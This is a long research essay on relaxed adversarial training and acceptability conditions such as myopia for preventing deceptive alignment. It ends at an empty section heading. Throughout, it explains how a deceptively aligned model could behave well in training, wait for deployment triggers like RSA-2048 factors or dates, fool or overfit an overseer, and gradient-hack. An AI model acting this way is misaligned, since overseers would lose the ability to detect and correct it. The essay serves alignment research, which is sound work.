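# Choosing a checkable acceptability condition for relaxed adversarial training: myopia, corrigibility and the requirements they must meet

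## Relaxed adversarial training and why it needs an acceptability condition

Relaxed adversarial training is a proposed method for training an AI model so that it never behaves catastrophically, even in situations that nobody can reproduce as a test. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary (a person or a program) searches for inputs that make the model fail, and developers train the model on those inputs. In the relaxed version, the adversary only has to describe a situation. An overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably there, and training penalizes the model if it would. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the idea, and Evan Hubinger developed it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), which came out of research at OpenAI with Christiano as mentor.

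The overseer needs a definition of "unacceptable" that it can check for inputs that do not exist yet. An acceptability condition, which Hubinger also calls an acceptability predicate, is meant to provide this. It is a property of a model that, if it holds, rules out catastrophic behavior.

### Good in training, catastrophic later

Developers train a model by gradient descent, making many small adjustments to its internal numbers, each meant to improve its score on the training examples. The score covers only those examples. Suppose a company trains an agent to reduce the number of open complaints in its support system, and the agent has no permission to delete anything during training. It can then score well only by solving customers' problems, so nobody can tell whether it aims to solve problems or to empty the list. The difference shows once the agent is allowed to delete complaints, because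 an agent that aims for an empty list can then get one without solving anything. Hubinger worries about far more capable models whose planning still works in new situations but serves the wrong goal.

Deceptive alignment is the hardest version to catch. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. The argument is that a model with its own goal may learn from its inputs what training rewards, and that doing what training rewards would let its goal survive into deployment, because gradient descent would change the goal if the model acted on it straight away. Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019) points out in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* that deceptive alignment requires a model with something to gain from cooperating now and defecting later. Such a model would behave well throughout training, so good behaviour in training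 is no evidence against deception.

Hubinger thinks that making acceptable behavior part of the score is too weak a remedy on its own, though he expects any safe system to do something like it. Training on such a score guarantees acceptable behavior only on average, and only for inputs that resemble the training inputs. The model may also learn a goal that differs from the one the score describes.

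Christiano therefore separates acceptability from performance and sets two requirements for the acceptability condition. First, we should be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns high reward on average. Second, requiring acceptable behavior at all times should not make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, as does failing to do anything interesting. Usefulness is measured by average reward, so occasional poor performance is tolerable as long as the model always behaves acceptably.

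### What testing can establish

Hubinger starts with the simplest dangerous model, one that misbehaves at random with some small probability. Let *p* be the probability that it behaves acceptably at any one step, and assume that all steps are independent and identically distributed: each is a fresh draw from the same distribution, in deployment just as in training. Assume also a uniform prior, meaning that before any testing every value of *p* between 0 and 1 looks equally likely. After *n* acceptable training steps, the probability density for *p* is (*n* + 1)*p*ⁿ. The chance of getting through *m* deployment steps without a failure is *p*ᵐ, which averages out under that density to (*n* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 1). The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

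**m / (m + n + 1)**

If *n* = 999,999, the chance of a failure over 10,000 deployment steps is 10,000/1,010,000, or about 1%. Over 1,000,000 steps it is 50%. This kind of testing is reassuring only when deployment is much shorter than training, and a widely used model runs for far longer than anyone tests it.

Hubinger concedes that the uniform prior is pessimistic. If one failure is survivable and lasting harm takes *d* failures, the chance of such harm drops from ε to very roughly ε to the power *d*, so for *d* = 2 a risk of 1% becomes about one in ten thousand. People can recover from a failure in the *n* steps but perhaps not in the *m* steps, and this is the important difference between them. Training the model further during deployment helps less than it might seem to, because a deployed system will still have to take some actions that nobody can undo.

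A model that defects on purpose is about as likely to defect in deployment as the pessimistic prior suggests. If it gains only by getting through training cleanly and then defecting at least once, it does best by choosing the *p* that maximizes *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*ᵐ). The chance of a defection in deployment is then *m*/(*m* + *n*), almost the same formula as the prior gives. This result assumes that the model cannot tell deployment from training. A deceptive model has a strong incentive to look for a difference, and finding one would let it behave well in training and defect in deployment.

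### Triggers that are easy to recognize and hard to produce

Christiano's example of such a difference is RSA-2048, a very large number from a past public factoring contest. It is the product of two primes that nobody had found when Hubinger wrote. A model might behave well unless its input contains the two factors, in which case it does something catastrophic. The model can recognize the factors with one multiplication, but the adversary can't find them, so it can understand the model perfectly and still have no input to train on. Someone may well publish the factors eventually, and then the deployed model fails. A date could also be the trigger, since text from a later year is a good sign that training is over.

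Hubinger's second trigger, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers), raised a further difficulty. RSA-2048 is known to be composite, so an adversary can at least prove that a text containing its factors is possible. In 2019 nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis could be proved, so an adversary that had to show the trigger was possible would fail.

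That part of the example is now out of date. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found in work with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

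The trigger therefore exists, and an adversary has an actual text to work from, which it lacks for RSA-2048. The remaining obstacle is size, since feeding in 17 million lines may be awkward. If a model trained earlier had carried this trigger, it would have passed every test before November 20, and the triggering text would then have appeared on the public internet. The example relies on the gap between finding the proof, which took more than a century and a half, and checking it, which took about a day. The proof does not remove the general problem, because a deceptive model could wait for a proof of any conjecture that is still open.

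### Describing the input instead of producing it

Christiano proposes that the adversary instead supply a pseudo-input, which is a description of a set of possible inputs. For example, the adversary can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without factoring the number. It must still be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs, and it must be easy for the adversary to find one on which the model misbehaves, if any exist. The first requirement rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", since every model would fail on those by definition.

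Someone must now judge behavior on an input that nobody can run. The proposed judge is an overseer made by amplification, in which a person consults copies of a model. The person passes parts of a hard question to the copies and combines their answers, and so can answer more than either the person or the model could alone. Developers can then train the model to imitate the person together with the copies, and repeat the process with the improved model. The idealized limit is HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can do the same, without end.

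In Christiano's scheme, the amplified model is both the adversary and the checker. As the adversary, it answers which pseudo-input is especially likely to make the plain model recommend something unacceptable. As the checker, it answers whether the plain model is in fact unacceptable on that pseudo-input. The penalty is 1 if it answers yes and 0 if it answers no.

Hubinger replaces this yes-or-no penalty with a probability:

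**penalty = P(the described situation occurs in deployment) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that it occurs)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the overseer estimates a 2% chance that the factors of RSA-2048 appear during deployment. It has inspected the model, found something that looks like a check for them, and estimates a 90% chance of unacceptable behavior if they appear. The penalty is the product of the two, 0.018. For a model with no such check, the second estimate might be 0.1%, which lowers the penalty to 0.00002. Unfair descriptions no longer need a special rule, because a situation that will almost certainly never arise has a first factor close to zero, so its penalty is also close to zero.

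If the overseer's estimates are right, the product is the probability that the situation arises and the model misbehaves in it. This product cannot exceed the total probability of misbehavior, and it equals that total when the description covers every case. The adversary therefore looks for the description with the largest product.

The approach depends on estimating the second factor. The overseer cannot do this by sampling, since it has no inputs that contain the factors, so it has to work out the estimate from the model's internals. Hubinger is somewhat hopeful about this, because a trigger that the model cannot recognize should not affect its behavior. Only the triggers it can recognize matter, and an overseer built from the same model ought to know about those. This is an argument that the estimate is possible in principle, but it does not provide a method for reading a trigger out of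 a large network.

### What adversarial training has achieved

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early test of the unrelaxed method. It came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, where Christiano proposed the project. The paper used a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce any new physical injury. A second model, the classifier, scored each proposed sentence and rejected those that seemed to introduce one. The paper defined a catastrophic failure as an injury that the classifier let through.

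The team attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it on what each round produced. First, contractors wrote injurious passages by hand that the classifier scored as safe. Then the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages to make more. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

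Adversarial training increased the average time contractors needed to find a failure from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. It made no measurable difference on ordinary, non-adversarial text, where every version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injurious passages. The failures contractors still found were milder, with injuries implied more often than stated, although the researchers could construct more blatant ones using the tool themselves.

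Doubling the attacker's time is a real gain, but attackers could still find a catastrophe in 44 minutes. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with the reliability the team had hoped for. He also loosely matched the two measurements to two strategies a deceptively aligned model could use. The time attackers need corresponds to a model that waits for an unmistakable sign of deployment, which the attacks imitate. The error rate on ordinary text would have to reveal a model that fails at random, so rarely that training would probably miss it. The experiment made the first kind of failure take longer to find but did not change the rate of the second.

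Latent adversarial training, a later method, perturbs the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and trains the model to behave well despite the perturbation. In the setup described in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), each training example has a prompt, a harmless answer and a harmful one. A 16-step inner search looks for the perturbation, within a fixed size limit, that does most to make the harmful answer more likely and the harmless one less likely. An outer loop then adjusts the model to resist that perturbation.

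The most recent results mainly concern how much data and compute the training needs. According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), earlier versions used 150,000 to 200,000 benign examples and 500 to 4,500 harmful ones. Its own method trains on 66 statements about personality traits, none of which mentions a harm. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a better trade-off between robustness and compute than full retraining gives. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) argues that training on activations can produce more persistent changes than training on inputs, because activations represent concepts more abstractly than words do.

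This comes closer to the relaxed proposal than Redwood's experiment did. An adversary that can change the activations might not have to factor RSA-2048. It could push the activations toward the state they would normally enter when the model recognizes the factors, then observe what the model does. But a model could encode its check in a form so scrambled that no small push reproduces that state, and a large enough push may make even a sound model misbehave. The training examples also include prewritten harmful answers, which suits a chatbot that should refuse certain requests, but nobody can write such an answer for a catastrophe that nobody has foreseen.

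Hubinger proposes that the overseer check a mechanistic property, one that concerns the model's internal workings, because inspection could in principle settle whether a model has it. Verifying a behavioral property, which concerns the model's outputs on all inputs, would mean trying every input. His candidates include myopia, roughly caring only about the present answer, and corrigibility, roughly accepting correction. To choose among candidates, he looks for the "easiest-to-train-and-verify property" such that every model that has it and earns high average reward is safe. A footnote relaxes this to cover only the models that we can actually find.

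## What the condition must satisfy and whether a check can survive training

Hubinger listed the requirements for an acceptability condition in a research agenda that he wrote around 2020 and never finished. He published this part in 2022, though his views on alignment have changed since he wrote it. The plan is to start with a model too simple to be deceptive and gradually make it more capable. An overseer inspects the model's internals along the way, and training penalizes any version that the overseer cannot show to be acceptable. Hubinger hopes that a model would have to become unacceptable before it could become deceptive, so that training could correct it in time.

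### Three properties and five regions

The framework describes every possible model by three yes-or-no properties. S holds if the model is not catastrophic, which for Hubinger mainly means it is not deceptive. A holds if the model satisfies the acceptability condition, and O holds if the overseer thinks it does. Even a useless model can satisfy S, as with Christiano's idea of acceptable behavior.

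Hubinger's basic acceptability requirement is that any model that meets the condition is not catastrophic (A implies S). His basic oversight requirement is that if a model is not catastrophic and the overseer approves of it, it meets the condition (S and O together imply A). The oversight requirement does not cover catastrophic models, because Hubinger does not want to depend on an overseer that no deceptive model could fool.

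Three yes-or-no properties allow eight combinations. The two requirements remove three of them and leave five regions.

| Not catastrophic (S) | Has the condition (A) | Overseer approves (O) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Effective region |
| Yes | Yes | No | Overseer-disallowed region |
| Yes | No | No | Acceptability-disallowed region |
| No | No | No | Detectable catastrophic region |
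| No | No | Yes | Undetectable catastrophic region |
| Yes | No | Yes | Removed by basic oversight |
| No | Yes | Yes | Removed by basic acceptability |
| No | Yes | No | Removed by basic acceptability |

Suppose the condition is myopia. A model whose objective has begun to include later answers, but which is not deceptive, is in the acceptability-disallowed region. A myopic model whose internals are too complex for the overseer to understand is in the overseer-disallowed region. Hubinger calls these two regions together the buffer zone, and the two catastrophic regions the danger zone.

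The overseer also approves of models in the undetectable catastrophic region, so its approval does not prove that a model is safe. Approval is good evidence of safety only if training has never entered the danger zone. The next two requirements therefore concern the path training takes.

### Keeping training out of the danger zone

The buffer requirement is that no single training step can take a model from the effective region into the danger zone. The oversight gradient requirement is that every step inside the buffer zone takes the model further from the danger zone. If both hold and the model starts outside the danger zone, it stays outside, because a step from the effective region can reach the buffer zone at most, and a step from the buffer zone moves the model away from danger.

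The buffer requirement fails if a model in the effective region becomes deceptive in one step and hides it well enough that the overseer still approves. The overseer then approves throughout, so nobody gets a warning. This could happen late in training even if it never happens early. When a weak model turns deceptive, it hides it badly and the overseer catches it, which looks like a safety margin. A more capable model may hide its deception well from the start, which would remove that margin.

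Catching a deceptive model does not solve the problem either. Training changes the model in whatever way most increases the overseer's approval, which for a model that deceives badly may mean learning to deceive well. The overseer would then stop detecting deception, just as it would if training had removed it. An advanced deceptive model might also steer its own training, which Hubinger calls gradient hacking. He therefore places the detectable catastrophic region in the danger zone and wants training to avoid it entirely.

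The oversight gradient requirement fails if a model enters the buffer zone, the overseer notices, and training still moves the model into the danger zone. This could happen, for example, if a gain in performance outweighs a drop in the probability that the overseer gives to A, since training rewards both. Suppose, with invented numbers and equal weights, that planning for later answers raises the performance score by 0.05 and lowers the overseer's probability by 0.02. The total rises by 0.03, so training favors the change. A large enough weight on the overseer's probability would reverse this, but the model would lose the extra performance.

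Nobody has shown how to guarantee either requirement for a real network. Hubinger points out that a small change in a network's parameters might greatly change what kind of model it is. If the overseer inspects the model only every *N* steps, the buffer has to be at least *N* steps wide, and very large models may change a lot in a few steps. Training also involves randomness, so he hopes only that the steps almost always lead away from danger. Even very rare exceptions could matter over a long training run. If each of a million steps had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing into the danger zone, the chance of at least one crossing would be about 63%.

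Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related concern among the limitations of its argument about misalignment, namely that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

### What a wide buffer costs

The last two requirements concern whether the method is practical to use. Performance competitiveness means the best model in the effective region is not much worse than the best non-catastrophic model of any kind. Deceptive models are deliberately excluded from this comparison. If they perform best, developers have to accept the lower performance or look for a different kind of model.

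This requirement is in tension with the buffer requirement. A stricter condition puts more harmless models in the buffer zone, which makes a single training step less likely to jump across it, but those models may include the most capable ones. In the extreme case, a condition that allows only models that give no output rules out deception by a wide margin, but the resulting model is useless. Hubinger's own example is a condition that specifies exactly how the model must work. Developers could then never train a model more competent than they know how to specify, so there would be no point in using machine learning.

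Training competitiveness means that adding the check does not make training much harder. The overseer has to reach a verdict reasonably quickly, so a good condition requires only a few simple things from the inspection tools. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) discusses a version in which the overseer inspects the model only occasionally. That version could be uncompetitive if training does not naturally produce models transparent enough to inspect, because the check would then hardly ever pass.

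### Checking for a precursor

The simplest choice would be to let A equal S and have the overseer look for deception directly. Basic acceptability would then hold by definition, but the acceptability-disallowed region would be empty, since no model could be harmless and still fail the condition. The only buffer left would be the harmless models that the overseer rejects by mistake.

Hubinger would rather check for something that has to change before a model can become deceptive than check for deception directly. Deceptive alignment benefits the model only later, so a myopic model would have to stop being myopic first. An overseer that sees this happening can respond while the model is not yet trying to hide anything. A direct check can only establish that the model is not deceptive yet, and if the model is already deceptive, the overseer has to outwit it.

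Hubinger has argued that anyone who has to judge an arbitrary finished model has already lost. One critic thought this too strong, because an overseer trained from start to finish to detect deception might become very good at it, unless the model is much smarter than the overseer. The critic agreed that watching all of training would make the guarantee much stronger. So the case for a precursor holds if direct detection is harder and less dependable, even if it isn't hopeless.

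### Does Rice's theorem rule out a direct check?

Hubinger also appeals to Rice's theorem, which concerns properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

The proof uses the fact that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops (the halting problem). For any program P, we can build a new program that runs P, discards the result and then behaves deceptively. The new program behaves deceptively only if P stops. An algorithm that perfectly detected deceptive behavior could therefore decide for every P whether it stops, so no such algorithm exists.

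This is a weak reason to prefer a precursor. The theorem applies to every nontrivial behavioral property, including myopia and corrigibility if someone defines them by a model's outputs, and there is a specific result of this kind for corrigibility.

It also does not quite apply to a single run of a neural network, which reads an input of limited length, performs a fixed number of operations and stops. In principle, someone could try every input, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, which is far too many to test. According to *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), deciding any nontrivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feedforward networks, where information passes through once. Under standard assumptions, this means that no efficient method works in every case. For systems that can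 carry out any computation, the problem is undecidable. An agent that can write and run code and keep notes without a time limit is closer to such a system than to a single pass through a network.

Inspecting a network's structure avoids part of this difficulty, because Rice's theorem does not cover facts about how a program is written, such as whether its code contains a particular instruction. If no connection leads from the part of a network that reads the date to the part that chooses its answer, the date cannot affect the answer, and an inspector can confirm this from the wiring. But the conditions people want are rarely this simple. "No part of this network ever represents later answers" is a claim about what the parts compute on every possible input, so checking it raises the same difficulty. Someone also has to show that the structure implies S, which is partly a claim about behavior.

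Rejecting whatever is unclear also avoids the limit set by the theorem, which only rules out a checker that is right about every program. Compilers for many programming languages already reject programs that they cannot show to be free of certain errors, including some that would have run correctly. Developers also need a verdict only on the models that training might pass through, not on every possible model.

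However, the checker will reject some good models. Agarwal similarly argues that a sound check that runs in reasonable time cannot also be complete over the full range of inputs. In Hubinger's framework, a good model that the checker rejects falls in the overseer-disallowed region. If the checker rejects too many capable good models, the method is no longer competitive. Rice's theorem therefore leaves room for a useful check, but it gives no reason to expect one that rejects few good models.

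### Training a model to pass the check

A more practical objection applies to a precursor as well. If training penalizes a model for failing a check, the model may learn to pass the check without having the property. If developers add the overseer's verdict to the score in a training process that would have produced an unsafe model, the new model may satisfy the condition. If it doesn't, they have made its bad behavior harder to detect. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimize for it.

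Hubinger agrees that this is one of the main concerns, but replies that the check only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then nothing is trying to trick the overseer, and the only danger is that gradient descent will produce a model that passes because of mistakes in the check. He regards this as ordinary overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of its training signal instead of what the signal was meant to measure, and thinks it is solvable.

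The reply does make the problem easier, since a blind search is less able to get past the overseer than a model that plans to. But overfitting can still do serious damage without any intention to deceive. Suppose training finds a model that is harmless and no longer myopic, but still looks myopic to the overseer. Basic oversight has then failed, and the next training steps can make the model deceptive while the overseer approves throughout, just as in the path with no buffer.

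Work from 2025 and 2026 found that training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it, although in some settings it makes the model behave better. So Hubinger's expectation that the problem is solvable has not been confirmed, and whether it is right probably depends a lot on how accurate the check is.

The usual defense against overfitting is to keep some test data out of training. Similarly, developers could hold back an inspection tool and use it only on the finished model. That works once or twice, but if they retrain whenever the tool finds a problem, they start selecting for models that pass this tool too.

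Still, selecting among finished models puts much less pressure on the check than adjusting a model against it at every step. If one training run in eight passes, the developers have only chosen one model from about eight. Hubinger's 2020 overview includes this option and calls it a "mulligan", a term from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah for a chance to throw the model away and start again. The drawback is that starting again doesn't make the next model more likely to pass.

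### Where training starts

The argument about paths also requires training to start from a safe point, because the buffer does not help if training begins inside the dangerous region. Hubinger calls this the safe initialization condition and keeps it separate from the six requirements because it does not depend on which acceptability condition developers choose.

The overseer may need to be safe from the start too. If it consists of people helped by copies of the model, a deceptive model would be helping to inspect itself. Hubinger suggests using an older version that developers already trust, and inspecting often enough that the new version cannot learn to fool the older one between checks. Trust in each version then depends on trust in the one before it, back to the first.

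Hubinger thinks the assumption is probably safe for a network that starts with random weights. One hypothesis about deep learning implies that the trained network may already exist as a smaller network inside the random one, so a deceptive network could in theory be there before training. He finds this unlikely because deception requires an understanding of the training process, which a random network almost certainly lacks.

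He was less confident about fine-tuning, in which developers first train a model to predict text and then try to make it safe. His example was GPT-3. Developers now build the leading models this way, with far more training after the first stage. His reason for trusting random networks does not apply to these models, because a model trained on a large part of the internet has learned a good deal about how companies train and test AI.

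This does not show that pretrained models start out deceptive, because a model can know about training without having a goal to protect from it, but developers still have to check. They could run the overseer during pretraining as well and start the argument from the randomly initialized network. That would make pretraining more expensive, and early on the model would be too weak to help inspect itself. They could instead inspect the model after pretraining, but that means judging an arbitrary finished model, which Hubinger designed the framework to avoid.

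### What overseers can verify now

The framework assumes tools that can show whether a model satisfies the condition. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team worked towards something like this by trying to break networks into understandable components and explain how those produce behavior. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved over the past year towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had already announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

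Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic has trained its model Claude to do this with its own activations, and Lindsey reports that the company runs monitors based on such tools on deployed models. The tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense. A translation can also show what a model is computing only on an input that somebody has, while an acceptability condition must also cover what the model would compute on inputs that nobody has, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

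An overseer can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) recommended this as a promising method in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but warned that it misses some misbehavior and may be fragile. Written reasoning seems to be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

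Any of these tools must meet a higher standard to be used in training than to be used for monitoring. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organization FAR.AI, says that lie detectors could help to develop aligned models if they held up under optimization pressure, but that "the research is not there yet".

Companies support their safety claims with many kinds of partial evidence. Anthropic argues in its August 2026 report that undetected, severe misalignment across a model's behavior is very unlikely. It relies on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. It concedes that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the test results as evidence.

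The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

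In Hubinger's terms, METR found some reason to believe S, although no one had verified an A. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable. If a model is harmless only because it cannot yet do much damage, further training can make it dangerous without changing its goals, and an overseer who relied on its weakness would have no precursor to watch for.

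## Myopia as the condition

Hubinger argues for myopia as the acceptability condition because a deceptively aligned model must have something to gain from defecting later. A myopic model cares only about its present answer or episode, so it has nothing to gain from defecting later and is not deceptively aligned. Most objections dispute that a myopic model has nothing to gain.

Hubinger concedes that myopia alone does not guarantee acceptability, because it limits what a model cares about without making the model competent. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) describes an agent that tries to imitate people, sees someone buying paperclips, concludes that people like to acquire paperclips, and turns the universe into them. The result is catastrophic even though the agent is myopic and is trying to do the right thing.

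### Kinds of myopia

Myopic training scores each action without counting later rewards, while myopic cognition means that the trained model's own objective covers only the present. Developers control the training, but an overseer has to verify the cognition. Xu and Hubinger say that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it. A deceptively aligned model, for example, could also score well in myopic training. They also say that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely.

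Myopic cognition could also mean two things. One is a short time horizon, where the agent's goals concern the world but only for a limited period. In the comments on Hubinger's 2019 post on corrigibility, alignment researcher Abram Demski objected that a system with a one-second horizon would use up all the world's resources in the first half second if that helped it in the second half. Developers would have to choose a horizon too short for anything like this to be possible, and Demski asked how short that would have to be.

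The other meaning of myopia is caring only about which answer one gives, not what the answer does to the world. Hubinger describes this version in the comments on *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021). For example, the agent might aim to write exactly what a certain person would write. Seizing resources would not help, because the agent can affect the world only through its answer, and by the time it does, the answer already matches or doesn't. This largely meets Demski's objection, but it requires a clear boundary between the agent and the world. Hubinger expects any precise definition of myopia to need one.

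### The button

Xu and Hubinger test the argument on a toy problem. Pressing a button gives an agent +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that refrains gives up reward now for more later, as a deceptive model does, so they want an agent that reliably presses. An agent that maximizes only this episode's reward might not press, even though it seems certain to.

Suppose the same kind of agent faces the button in every episode and knows that it reasons the same way each time. Its predecessor then very probably made the same choice it makes now. If both press, the agent gets +1 from its own press and −10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9. If neither presses, it gets 0. Refraining therefore looks better by 9, even though the agent cares only about this episode. The agents never communicate, but each treats its own choice as evidence of what the others chose, which is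 called superrationality. In real training, the benefit that each version receives from earlier ones could be its own existence or a small chance of being deployed.

Uncertainty about the time has a similar effect. Change the button so that pressing it costs 10 to every agent after step 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 will press. An agent that doesn't know the step has to consider that the penalty may fall on itself. If it gives probability *q* to being past step 1,000, then pressing is worth

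**1 − 10q**

which is negative once *q* is above 10%. A model that cannot tell training from deployment is in much the same position, and might deceive because it may turn out to be the one that benefits. This is awkward for developers, who have good reasons to keep a model from recognizing tests.

A third variant is based on the counterfactual mugging puzzle. One button ends the environment and gives the agent +1. Another gives the agent −1 and the previous episode's agent +10. An agent that already exists seems to have no reason to press the second button, unless its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether it should exist. In that case, pressing the button makes the agent more likely to exist. Xu and Hubinger add that the predecessor may not need a simulation, since it could reason about what its successor would do. A deployed model that thought this way might defer to the goals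 of earlier versions of itself.

The last difficulty is that a myopic agent can be unsafe even without clever reasoning. An agent could have the myopic goal "do not press the button". Any sequence of actions, however bad, perfectly satisfies some myopic goal, so Xu and Hubinger conclude that knowing a model is myopic is "never wholly sufficient to guarantee safety". A model could even have the myopic goal of doing well at gradient descent, and so perform well in training without being safe. They doubt that this matters much in practice, because such a goal seems more complicated than most reasonable training objectives and they see no series of small improvements that would lead to it. That may be right, but it is a claim about what training tends to produce, so an overseer who wants a guarantee has to check the model's goal as well as how far ahead it looks.

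### Decision theories that refuse the deal

All but the last of these problems come from how the agent reasons about its choices. Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory", under which an agent always defects against copies of itself, never wonders which time step it is in, and never pays in a counterfactual mugging. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, meets most of these requirements. But it does worse than rival theories on many such problems, so an agent that uses it has a reason to modify itself to use a different one.

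In a later comment on their post, a commenter argues that the usual form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, already teaches reward-seeking agents to defect in such cases if training includes those cases. The commenter is less confident about an agent's uncertainty over its place in time, because training puts little or no pressure on it.

Hubinger's proof of concept is LCDT, a modified causal decision theory. An LCDT agent predicts what other agents will do, but when it compares its options it assumes that its choice cannot affect any other agent's decision. Its own later selves count as other agents. Deceiving an overseer is useful only if it changes what the overseer decides, so an LCDT agent has no reason to do it. In the button problem, it takes its predecessor's choice as fixed and presses for the +1. Hubinger says LCDT also removes any incentive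 to build a far-sighted successor, and so shows that a system which only imitates HCH is possible.

The drawback of LCDT is that the model needs a built-in concept of what an agent is. Hubinger considers this too complicated to be natural and does not expect the final solution to look much like LCDT. The overseer would also have to verify the concept. If the model did not count a committee or an automated filter as an agent, LCDT would give it no reason to avoid deceiving them. LCDT also suits only some goals. It fits imitation better than getting things done directly, because an LCDT agent assumes it cannot influence other agents. If it wanted someone to open a door, it would see no benefit in asking.

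### Penalizing power instead

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thought that myopia had "the wrong shape". A model deceives because it can do more for its goal later, once it has more power. Turner proposed verifying that a model pursues its objective while penalizing itself for becoming more able to achieve it. This would directly address the motive for deception, and Turner expected it to reduce the model's capabilities less than myopia would.

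David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, replied that someone would have to balance the objective and the penalty correctly. Turner answered that a rough setting is enough. Developers need a lower bound on how much worse a catastrophe is than a reasonable plan, and some idea of how much reasonable plans can achieve. Demski worried more generally that penalties are obstacles, and that their designers have to anticipate how something smarter will get around them. Turner was also unsure whether the penalty would carry over to other systems the agent builds.

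Hubinger replied that how much is lost by requiring myopia depends on how developers train the model. Much would be lost for a system that learns human values and then acts on them. Under amplification, myopia helps. A non-myopic model would act to make the person it imitates easier to predict, perhaps by returning blank text whenever that person consults it. A myopic model optimizes only for matching the person's current answer, which brings it closer to HCH. Hubinger admitted that without a guarantee of myopia, a capable model might only be pretending to be myopic.

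Turner's proposal could still suit a system that isn't built by amplification. As an acceptability condition, it looks at least as hard to check as myopia, because the overseer would have to confirm that the model measures its own power correctly.

### Can a myopic model make far-reaching plans?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, raised a more basic objection in 2021. He argued that an AI powerful enough to matter would have to do something like design microscopic machinery that works as intended for hours or days. In his view, this design work is itself far-sighted, even if the system's individual parts, such as transistors, contain no model of the future. He endorsed another commenter's summary that if an AI's plans succeed in bringing about specifically chosen, far-reaching consequences, the AI must have reasoned about those consequences.

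Hubinger agreed with that summary but denied that it counts against myopia. A model that imitates HCH would reason about distant consequences whenever HCH would, and could use deduction, search and prediction to do so. The purpose of this reasoning would be to produce the same output as HCH, and the model's objective would not depend on whether the consequences came about. Hubinger argued that such a model has no incentive to deceive.

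The commenter dxu, guessing at Yudkowsky's views, argued that if HCH would deceive people in some situation, a good imitation of it would too. An imitation too poor to reproduce the deception would probably also be too poor to reproduce useful planning, since both come from the same reasoning about consequences. Hubinger replied by proposing to imitate something that would not deceive anyone. An efficient imitation of HCH would still be worth having, because running HCH itself would require far too many copies of a person.

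This reply works only if HCH is both safe and capable enough. Hubinger thinks it is safe but probably not capable enough, and suggests stronger myopic goals, such as finding the hypothesis that maximizes its plausibility, as judged by HCH, times its fit to the data. The exchange ended without agreement on whether any goal of this kind is powerful enough.

If a useful myopic model has to think about the future, an overseer can't establish myopia by checking that the model never represents the future, a consequence that neither side of the exchange dwelt on. The overseer has to find out what the model uses its representations of the future for, which is much harder to determine by inspecting the network.

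### What myopic training does

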